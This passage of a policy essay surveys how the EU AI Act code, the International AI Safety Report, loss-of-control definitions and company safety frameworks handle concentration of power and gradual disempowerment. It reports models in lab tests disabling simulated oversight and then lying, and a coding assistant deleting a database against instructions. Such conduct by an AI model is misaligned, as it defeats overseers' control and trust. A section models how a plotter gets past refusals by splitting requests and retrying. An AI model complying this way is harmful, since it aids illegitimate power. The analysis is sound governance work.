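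Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act strongly objected that the draft presented compulsory obligations as "entirely voluntary" (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, called the new tests a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria" (DutchNews, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025). In a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaign groups protested against the weaker treatment of fundamental rights and of sexual abuse images.

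CDT's analysis, the most detailed, argued that it was a mistake to make each risk pass a further test, because a model that passes the Act's threshold has already qualified as dangerous. A flaw in a widely used model can do great harm because it affects so many people, even if weaker models have the same flaw. CDT also doubted that other laws would cover the risks that fail the further test. The law on online platforms, for example, requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many AI developers don't run a service that large.

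Companies and some lawyers wanted the code to demand less. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised provisions that went beyond the Act, and a legal critique on Verfassungsblog (2025) also found that the draft exceeded the Act's obligations. In *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face said that the first draft's list of risks was too narrow and too speculative. The company suspected that the drafters had chosen risks that the largest developers already tracked and would therefore accept. It called loss of control a speculative notion without a clear definition, and wanted more attention to failures of badly deployed AI in essential services. In July 2026 Hugging Face became the victim of the best-known loss of control so far, though its point about the missing definition was fair at the time.

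The chairs had the stronger argument on the wording of the Act, because the definition begins with risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Their point about other laws is much weaker for concentration of power than for discrimination. An employer that uses AI to choose staff can check whether the system rejects too many women, and courts can punish the employer. A ministry can't easily find a secret loyalty that the developer has built into a model, so only the developer or an expert auditor can look for one. Laws on data protection and digital markets don't require anyone to look.

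The final text was a compromise. Discrimination stayed optional, but companies now had to search for other risks in a structured way and describe the process to the AI Office. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he and others had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. Concentration of power was added to the list at this stage, although the critics had mostly written about discrimination, abuse images and elections. The final text did not restore "human agency", the phrase closest to what people lose in slow displacement.

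In their statement on the final text, the chairs continued to favour a narrow reading, urging the Commission to say clearly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, and worried that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold. A narrow reading is a reasonable way to spare small companies, but raising the threshold would also spare them, without making it easier for the largest developers to ignore concentration of power.

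### What has happened since enforcement began

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, so to punish a company for ignoring concentration of power, the Commission would have to show that the risk met the Act's definition. That would again depend on how the words "specific to" are interpreted.

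Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) summarizes the Commission's announcement as saying that developers of the most advanced models must address risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights. The inclusion of fundamental rights suggests that the Commission doesn't regard the four compulsory risks as everything the law covers. The list omits concentration of power, but it also omits biological and nuclear weapons, which every signatory has to assess, so omission from such a short list is weak evidence of the Commission's priorities.

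On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An employee who found a secret loyalty could use the channel without having to show that more than 50 people might die.

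Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The hack of Hugging Face a few weeks earlier had shown that broad reporting rules don't guarantee that officials hear first. 高 reports Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the hack from a company's blog post. The hack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which companies have five days to report, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the rules covered models it was still testing.

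Outsiders can't easily tell what signatories have done about the optional risks. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information. If a public framework doesn't mention concentration of power, the company may have studied the risk carefully and kept the result confidential, or it may have dismissed the risk in a single sentence that only the AI Office has read.

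The AI Office could settle this without revealing any company's secrets. It receives the full reports, so it could publish how many signatories listed concentration of power as a possible risk, how many kept it, and which of the three tests the rest said it failed. It must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. If most companies have dropped the risk because it isn't "specific" enough, the drafters could add it to the compulsory list, though companies would probably object that this goes beyond the Act. The Commission could answer part of that objection with guidance that a risk remains specific to high-impact capabilities even after cheaper models catch up.

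## Expert reports and the definition of loss of control

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 also started a regular scientific review of advanced AI, so that officials in different countries could work from the same evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. The report defines loss of control more narrowly than the EU code does, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

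Their chapter on the subject instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose governments could stop a rogue system only by switching off every data centre in Europe for a month. They would have a clear path to regaining control, but an extremely costly one, so only the chapter's wording would cover this case. Neither wording requires deaths or financial losses. According to the report, some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", so a takeover with survivors counts.

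As with the EU code's definition, a coup with obedient AI doesn't count, because somebody still controls the AI.

### Losing control of a machine

Other expert groups have written their own definitions. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared several of them in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) and found no consensus.

| Definition | What happens | Harm mentioned | Way back |
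|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025, on research priorities | Advanced AI operates outside human control | None | No clear path |
| RAND, 2025, on emergency planning | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately | Unintended and potentially catastrophic | Not mentioned |
| Shanghai dialogue, 2025, a statement by international experts | AI operates outside anyone's control | Catastrophic and existential risks | Not mentioned |
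| Gladstone Action Plan, 2024 | AI becomes so capable that it escapes all efforts to contain its impact | None specified | None, by implication |

The differences can matter in an emergency. An AI system that caused a catastrophe over a weekend and then stopped working might meet RAND's definition but not the Singapore one, because people would soon regain control. Stix and colleagues also found that some researchers associate loss of control with superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

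All the definitions, though, involve people losing control of an AI system, which is the point that matters most for disempowerment. Even RAND's wording doesn't seem to cover a coup. A president who ignores parliament has escaped adequate oversight, but the AI is doing what the president wants, so at least the president intends the consequences.

### Where slow erosion appears

A footnote limits the Safety Report's chapter to "active" loss of control. In the passive kind, which is close to slow displacement, society relies on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens. According to the footnote, a later section on human autonomy partly covers similar scenarios.

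The writers must have known the wider arguments, because they included Duvenaud and Douglas, who helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment; Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote about AI-enabled coups; and Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative account. Bengio explains in a foreword that, after extensive consultation, they narrowed this edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left broader social effects largely to other bodies, such as a new scientific panel at the United Nations, a division of work much like the one at Bletchley.

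The section on labour markets describes how slow displacement might begin. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, but other research found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Some economists expect new kinds of work to replace the old, while others think wages and employment could fall sharply if AI becomes better than people at nearly every task. Income may also shift from workers to shareholders.

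These are mostly effects on people's livelihoods, and the labour section ends with how to support displaced workers without holding back productivity. It does not cover the question Kulveit and colleagues would ask next, which is what happens to a government that no longer needs its workers' taxes. A reader could accept every finding in the section and conclude that generous unemployment benefits would solve the problem.

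The losses described in the section on autonomy are mainly psychological. One study found that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. This is an example of "automation bias", the tendency to trust automated systems too much. Another study found that writing with a chatbot shifted people's opinions towards the ones it suggested. AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional relationships, have tens of millions of users. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, although others find that companions reduce it.

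All of this concerns individuals. Bengio and colleagues define "collective autonomy" in the report's glossary as the capacity of a group to form and act on shared goals, but they say very little about it in the section. Their clearest treatment of collective influence is a few sentences under "evidence gaps", where they write that people with weaker decision-making skills might oversee AI badly, making institutions less accountable. They add that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and affect society as a whole. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that researchers have no methods for measuring the combined effects.

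That is a fair description of the evidence, but it doesn't fully explain why active loss of control gets a chapter and the passive kind gets a few sentences. Bengio and colleagues describe the active kind as having uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, which is equally true of slow displacement. The active kind has better experimental evidence. In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Nobody can run a comparable test on a whole economy, so a review that relies on experiments will tend to neglect risks that can't be reproduced in a laboratory.

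### What happened to market concentration

The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The 2026 edition still covers single points of failure but has no section on market concentration. Its passage on risk management explains that a few models, mostly American and Chinese, support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault could spread through all of them. The passage treats concentration as an engineering weakness, which is separate from the question of who owns the models and what the owners might demand for keeping them available.

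The published explanation for the narrower scope doesn't settle why market concentration was dropped. It lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as subjects that only the 2025 edition addressed, but not market concentration. The focus on frontier capabilities doesn't obviously explain the change either, since the new edition still covers labour markets, which are just as much a matter of economics. In another foreword, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, even describes the new edition as reviewing "concentration of power". Perhaps the writers thought other chapters covered the subject well enough, or that monopoly was a matter for competition authorities. Either way, an official who uses the list of risks as a checklist will not find the seizure of power on it.

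### Putting a price on loss of control

Without a usable definition of loss of control, officials might raise false alarms over minor failures or miss the early signs of serious ones. To address this, Stix and colleagues looked at what researchers describe when they use the term, rather than proposing another definition.

They reviewed 130 works and picked out the passages that explained in some detail how an outcome came about. They kept the 40 scenarios that could reasonably fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the EU code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. They then narrowed these to the 12 whose outcomes were specific enough to estimate an economic cost.

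They wanted to place each scenario on two scales. Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence means how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. Stix and colleagues used money to measure both. Larger wars, pandemics and hurricanes do cost more than smaller ones, and longer blackouts and recessions cost more than shorter ones, so money is a reasonable indicator of each. They converted a cost of $d$ dollars into a score with

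$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} d}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. Applying the formula to five of their estimates gives:

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals billions and bribes people to approve its code | The sum in the story | $3 billion | 64 |
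| A security AI locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons worldwide | The cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down a network of automated companies | The fall in world output from 1929 to 1932 | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| AI kills everyone | Two estimates of what humanity is worth | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

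These figures are rough. The hurricane estimate is the midpoint between $25.4 trillion and $1.28 trillion. The higher number assumes the American economy would lose the same share of a year's output that Hurricane Maria cost Puerto Rico in 2017, about 87%. The lower number comes from a similar calculation for Hurricane Sandy. For extinction, Stix and colleagues averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate of $600 trillion that valued each life at $50,000.

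They then divided the scale into three degrees. A "deviation" costs less than $1.4 billion and is easy to contain. They set this threshold by adjusting a $1 billion figure for inflation. That figure was the minimum cost for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event in a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security. Deviations include a coding assistant that deleted a company's database despite instructions not to change anything. Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control, though some may be early warnings of it. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as the main example. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded and four strict.

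This is useful for emergency planning. An official who hears that a company has lost control of its AI can ask whether the likely damage is closer to a deleted database or to a pandemic, and respond accordingly.

### What the price leaves out

The three degrees do not include permanent disempowerment. Stix and colleagues say in a footnote that their method excludes human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". The 130 works included the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, but disempowerment is not one of the seven categories into which Stix and colleagues sorted the final scenarios.

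A simple formula shows what such a filter does. Let $n_D$ be the number of disempowerment scenarios in the literature and $n_O$ the number of all others, and let $p_D$ and $p_O$ be the shares of each that someone can price. Disempowerment's share of the final list is then

$$\frac{n_D\,p_D}{n_D\,p_D + n_O\,p_O}$$

If nobody can put a price on disempowerment, $p_D$ is zero and disempowerment makes up none of the list, however often researchers have written about it. Stix and colleagues infer from the eight bounded cases that researchers mostly discuss this middle degree. But their filter had already removed 28 of the 40 scenarios (70%), and those may have differed from the ones that remained. It is safer to conclude that most scenarios that someone can price are bounded.

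Some disempowerment was counted as extinction. Two of the four extinction cases come from arguments by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment, so it was reasonable to treat his argument as an extinction case. Carlsmith calls extinction only "one salient route" to disempowerment, which is a much weaker reason for counting the whole outcome as everybody's death.

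Of the five priced scenarios, the network of automated companies is the closest to slow displacement. It comes from a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies run by AI keep producing and trading until humanity has to work out how to physically stop them. In the best case, people succeed but suffer decades of economic disruption. Stix and colleagues estimate that this disruption would cost $16.7 trillion, but they count no losses from the years when people lacked control.

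Using one cost estimate for both scales also gives every scenario the same score for severity and persistence, so all twelve lie on a straight line. The chart therefore can't show an outcome that does little economic damage but lasts forever, such as a comfortable takeover. The estimated cost of that takeover would depend on an arbitrary choice between measuring lost property and lost output. If AI systems take all property, the former owners have lost $487 trillion, and the takeover scores almost as high as extinction. If an economist measures output instead, and the economy booms after the takeover, there is no loss, and the formula can't produce a score because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

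Stix and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say economic impact may be an imperfect measure, and suggest that later researchers could use health or well-being. They note that extinction was unusually easy to price, which may have distorted the results. Their open questions include scenarios that are high in severity but low in persistence, or the reverse, and how to quantify disempowerment when people survive. They also had a good reason to keep to concrete cases, because vague scenarios could make officials dismiss the whole subject as speculation.

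The *Playbook*'s causal theory also excludes slow displacement and a seizure of power, so better measurement would not be enough to bring them in. Like Kulveit and colleagues' account, the theory starts with competition, which pushes firms and governments to give AI more permissions and more sensitive work until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". Stix and colleagues even call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", since it may be hard to say when control was lost. But they think that actual harm requires a malfunction to trigger it, either an AI with the wrong goals or an ordinary software failure. Slow displacement and the seizure scenario could both happen with every system working perfectly.

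Their practical advice is more widely useful than their theory. They recommend keeping AI out of some high-stakes settings and giving it only the access and permissions that its task requires. A ministry that did this to guard against malfunctions would also leave more decisions to people. These limits would do less to constrain a president, who can decide what the task requires.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

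Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject never establishes what control is. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people do not control the sunrise, which happens whatever they do, or a lottery they hope to win. Control also does not have to be over anything in particular.

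They list four requirements, which are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a parliament wants to halve child poverty.

- It must be able to set this goal, and to change it if circumstances change or the plan fails.
- It needs a working "control loop". Statisticians measure poverty, ministers decide what to do, officials pay out benefits, and the statisticians measure again.
- It needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A benefits office that copes in ordinary years but collapses in a recession doesn't have it.
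- The parts of the system must have compatible goals. If the housing ministry is rewarded for raising rents, it will undo the benefits office's work.

AI can undermine any of these without gaining control of anything. Suppose fraudsters use chatbots to send the benefits office a million convincing false claims. The office can't check them all, so it pays the wrong people or stops paying. Parliament can no longer reduce poverty, even though no AI system has taken power, escaped or pursued goals of its own. Chin and colleagues describe milder versions that already happen, such as AI-generated evidence that courts struggle to verify and large numbers of poor papers that overwhelm scientific reviewers. Producing such material takes far less effort than refuting it.

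People can also lose capacity by using AI willingly. In one experiment that Chin and colleagues cite, people who had practised fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57% of them once it was withdrawn, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. The result doesn't show that anyone has lost control of something important. Chin and colleagues accept that losing a skill is harmless if a better one replaces it, as matches replaced rubbing sticks together. The loss matters when the people who have lost the skill are supposed to take over if the AI fails.

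On this view, control depends on whose goals are at stake and how important those goals are. A government can gain control while its citizens lose it, or everyone can lose some at once. Chin and colleagues cite a report that three companies handled 88% of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections, so a failure at one of them could disrupt many firms at the same time.

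### The four scenarios

| Scenario | Safety Report | *Playbook* | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with survivors | Yes | Yes if the AI malfunctioned, but its degree depends on how someone prices it | Yes, for humanity's larger goals |
| Slow displacement | Only as the passive kind, outside the main chapter | No | Yes |
| Seizure by a few | No, because the rulers control the AI | No | Yes, for everyone except the rulers |
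| Lasting suffering | Only if AI runs it outside anyone's control | Only if a malfunction caused it | Yes, but no worse than a comfortable loss of control |

The requirement that goals not be a foregone conclusion matters in cases where people live comfortably. People under a benevolent AI government want food and get it every day, but this is no evidence of control, because the food would arrive whatever they did. They might still choose their friends, plant gardens and write novels. The definition can therefore distinguish the control individuals keep over their private lives from the control humanity has lost over its future.

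It also covers seizures of power without a separate theory. The rulers can set and achieve more goals than before and everyone else can set and achieve fewer, whether or not the AI obeyed.

A definition of loss of control based on goals does worst on lasting suffering. A well-fed population that cannot influence anything and a population of torture victims have both lost control, and the definition can't fully express why the second outcome is so much worse. The victims have also lost control of their daily lives, which explains some of the difference, but two people with equally little control can suffer very differently. Including this outcome therefore still requires a measure of suffering.

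### Whether the broad definition covers too much

Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. Their examples include Klarna and Starbucks in South Korea. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced customer-service staff with an AI assistant, then started hiring again after service got worse. Starbucks used an AI-written slogan to launch a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of a 1980 massacre, after seven people had approved the campaign, some without opening the attachments. Both companies failed to achieve their goals, partly because of AI. But if a law required reports of every such failure, officials would spend much of their time reading about poor customer service and marketing mistakes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a similar fault.

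Ordinary competition would also count as loss of control. If a bakery that has always met its sales target loses customers to a rival with better AI, it can no longer reliably achieve a reasonable goal. Most people would say it has lost business rather than control. Chin and colleagues leave the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and the people setting the goals, so a company could also lose or regain control under this definition by changing its targets.

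Loss of control is hard to define for humanity as a whole for a different reason. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. But people have at least sometimes set a global goal and achieved it, as when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so it goes too far to say that humanity never had any control to lose. Such partial and occasional control is hard to measure, and observers could easily mistake a bad decade of diplomacy for a permanent loss.

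These objections count against using the broad definition as a legal trigger, which Chin and colleagues don't propose. They offer it as a way to explain how harm comes about, and don't ask others to give up narrower definitions. The Safety Report's definition is clearly better for deciding when to shut down a rogue system, because the people responsible have to recognise the event within hours. The broad definition is better for deciding what else to monitor.

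The definition could become more practical if officials focused on the part about being able to change goals, which Chin and colleagues emphasize. They accept that every system sometimes fails, and want people to remain able to choose new goals and rebuild when that happens. Klarna lost some control of its customer service but could still hire people, so its loss was temporary. A country whose citizens could no longer change the goals of its AI-run ministries would have no similar way to regain control, even if every ministry performed superbly.

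Governments could test for disempowerment without estimating deaths or financial losses. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A tax office could work without its AI systems for a few days each year and record what share of its normal work it still gets done. If that share fell from 90% to 40% over a decade, the office would be warned while it could still retrain staff. Dependence alone isn't disempowerment, since many countries depend on electricity and still govern themselves. Officials would therefore also need to check whether a newly elected government can still change what the ministries' AI systems do.

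## Company safety frameworks and model rules

AI companies already test regularly what their models can do, but they don't test how much people depend on them. They describe these tests in safety frameworks, which California law now requires from large developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly test whether their models can help with weapons, hacking and automating AI research. Their concerns about power and human influence appear mainly in the rules they train their models to follow instead.

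### What counts as severe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with smaller harms elsewhere. In May 2026, it still called this framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but it also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the law. That document includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the company's own threshold is at least 40 times the legal one for deaths and 200 times for money.

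The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk without figures, as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic handles California's definition in a separate document. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would easily count under the policy's definition, even if nobody died. But the definition matters less than the four thresholds Anthropic uses to decide what to look for, and none of them is specifically about dictatorship.

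Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. For misuse, these levels refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological and chemical; nuclear only as a research topic | Biological and chemical | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear |
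| Hacking | Yes | Not one of the four thresholds | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI acting against its developer | Research topic | Yes | Yes, at a lower "tracked" level |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | Yes, but exploratory |
| Seizure of power | No | Only through automated research | No |

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm ($P$), tests that measure the ability ($M$), severe harm as defined above ($S$), and something that people could not do with the tools of about 2021 ($N$). The harm must also be either immediate ($I$) or impossible to remedy ($J$):

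$$T = P \land M \land S \land N \land (I \lor J)$$

Slow displacement could meet the last criterion, because a harm can be impossible to remedy without being sudden. It might also reach the dollar threshold. The 500,000 displaced office workers in the earlier California example would lose $200 billion in wages over five years. But their employers would produce as much as before at lower cost, so an economist might find no damage. A bigger obstacle is that testing a model can't show how many employers will use it to replace people.

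Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to addressing power concentration. It covers AI that could do the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress might cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as weapons, robotics and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

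Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they improve ninefold, so doubled progress would be $9^2$, or 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't count as dramatic acceleration, even if it would have been much slower without AI. That definition is reasonable for detecting an intelligence explosion, but it could miss a company that progresses at the usual rate after AI has replaced most of its staff, leaving its leaders with far fewer colleagues to persuade.

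### What happens at a limit

OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". The company must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

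Google sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, Google's staff assess it and prepare a response. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, they must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomed the April 2026 update as an improvement but criticised it for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

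Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a plan for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It now makes a weaker promise, to delay its most capable models when it is clearly ahead or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

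Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but a shopkeeper who replaces staff to keep up with competitors is reasoning the same way. This kind of competition drives gradual disempowerment, and it is hard for one company to resist even when its leaders see the danger.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. The highest risk level for persuasion applied to a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In August 2024, OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o as a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other three categories. It dropped the persuasion category from the framework eight months later.

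OpenAI gave several reasons. Its rules for models already banned political manipulation, its rules for customers already banned political campaigning, and it investigated influence operations. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, so it was supporting state laws and a technical standard for showing where images and other content come from. Finally, it concluded that persuasion did not fit the five criteria, but did not say which ones it failed.

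Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the new framework. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception as a risk while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people in authoritarian states.

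A hypothetical election shows why the criteria fit poorly. Suppose 40 million people vote, and one of two candidates would normally win with 51%. A quarter of the voters ask a chatbot about politics, and it persuades a net 5% of them to switch to the other candidate. Those 500,000 people reduce the expected winner's total from 20.4 million votes to 19.9 million and raise the other candidate's from 19.6 million to 20.1 million, which reverses the result. Nobody has died, and the harm can't be measured in money. If the new government then cancels the next election, the harm may also be impossible to remedy.

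OpenAI was right that testing a model can't reveal a whole influence campaign, which also depends on who runs it and whom it reaches. The same is true of a terrorist attack, but OpenAI still measures how much its models would help a terrorist. Its earlier persuasion ratings show that it could measure persuasion at least roughly.

Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for it, including studies with human participants. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs" and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory. It also advises against very costly security for such models, reasoning that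 the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. But people can respond to slow harm only if they notice it, and successful manipulation makes them less likely to notice.

OpenAI put manipulation back on its list of risks in 2026, in the document it wrote to comply with the law. The document gives OpenAI's estimates of the probability and severity of the other three risks, and describes three tiers of capability for each. It has no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with that risk.

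### Rules for how a model behaves

A threshold commits the company to a response once a model reaches a given level of capability, whereas a behavioural rule covers what the model does when someone makes a request. The company can train the model to follow a rule without first defining the harm in deaths or dollars, so a rule about illegitimate power is much easier to write than a threshold for it.

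Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models, includes two such rules. Whatever its instructions, Claude must never help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and must never help kill or disempower most of humanity. Anthropic reasons, much as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do, that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, so Claude should refuse as a soldier or official might. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A president who cancelled elections through formally valid orders could fail this test.

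OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Since 2025 it has included the principles that humanity should control how AI is used, and that OpenAI will not let people use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. Microsoft published a draft code in September 2026 that ranks human control above finishing a task, according to the magazine THE Journal. Its models would have to accept being shut down, and would have to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. These rules would help against a rogue system, but the person leading a coup may be the one with authority over the system.

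These rules have a practical weakness. A plotter can divide a coup into small requests, such as a staff list, a patrol schedule and a draft decree. If a model refuses each request with probability $q$, the plotter needs $n$ of them, and can try each one $k$ times, the chance of getting them all is

$$(1-q^k)^n$$

If a plotter needs a model to comply with 20 requests, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of refusal, the plotter succeeds 12% of the time with one try per request, but 98% of the time with up to three. Asking human officers again would be far riskier, because an officer who refuses may also warn someone. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse openly, but for now essentially rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. That restriction is sensible while models misread situations, but it makes Claude a weaker check than a human official who is willing and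 able to report wrongdoing.

A company could turn such a rule into a threshold by giving each model repeated attempts at simulated coups and withholding any model that completed too many.

### Slow erosion and a company's own leaders

Rules for models can do little about the slow displacement of people by AI. A firm that asks Claude to automate its claims department is making an ordinary, legal request. Anthropic's absolute rules apply to flagrant cases, where Claude would knowingly be doing something the rules forbid, and automating a single office job is far from such a case. If Claude refused anyway, the firm would buy another model.

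The constitution addresses part of the cultural side of the problem by asking Claude to help people reason for themselves and to avoid encouraging dependence that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This could prevent real harm in conversations like those that Sharma and colleagues studied. But people who reason well may still have no job or political influence.

A company's leaders can rewrite a model's rules or train another model without them. Safety frameworks could constrain these leaders, but mostly don't. Google has concluded that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now against insiders who might misuse its models for weapons, hacking or manipulation. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its upcoming security standard had to protect against, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main threats did not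 depend on theft.

Anthropic takes insiders more seriously in its current policy. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers should show that even staff with the most access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO". But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone.

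The company plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and for training that departs from the constitution. This might catch someone building a secret loyalty into a model, as long as the AI searching the logs isn't disloyal too. The chief executive and one other officer normally approve the company's risk reports, which would be a poor safeguard against a plot by the chief executive. However, at least 200 employees also receive the reports in full, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet about a warning.

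### What Amodei warns about and what he would test

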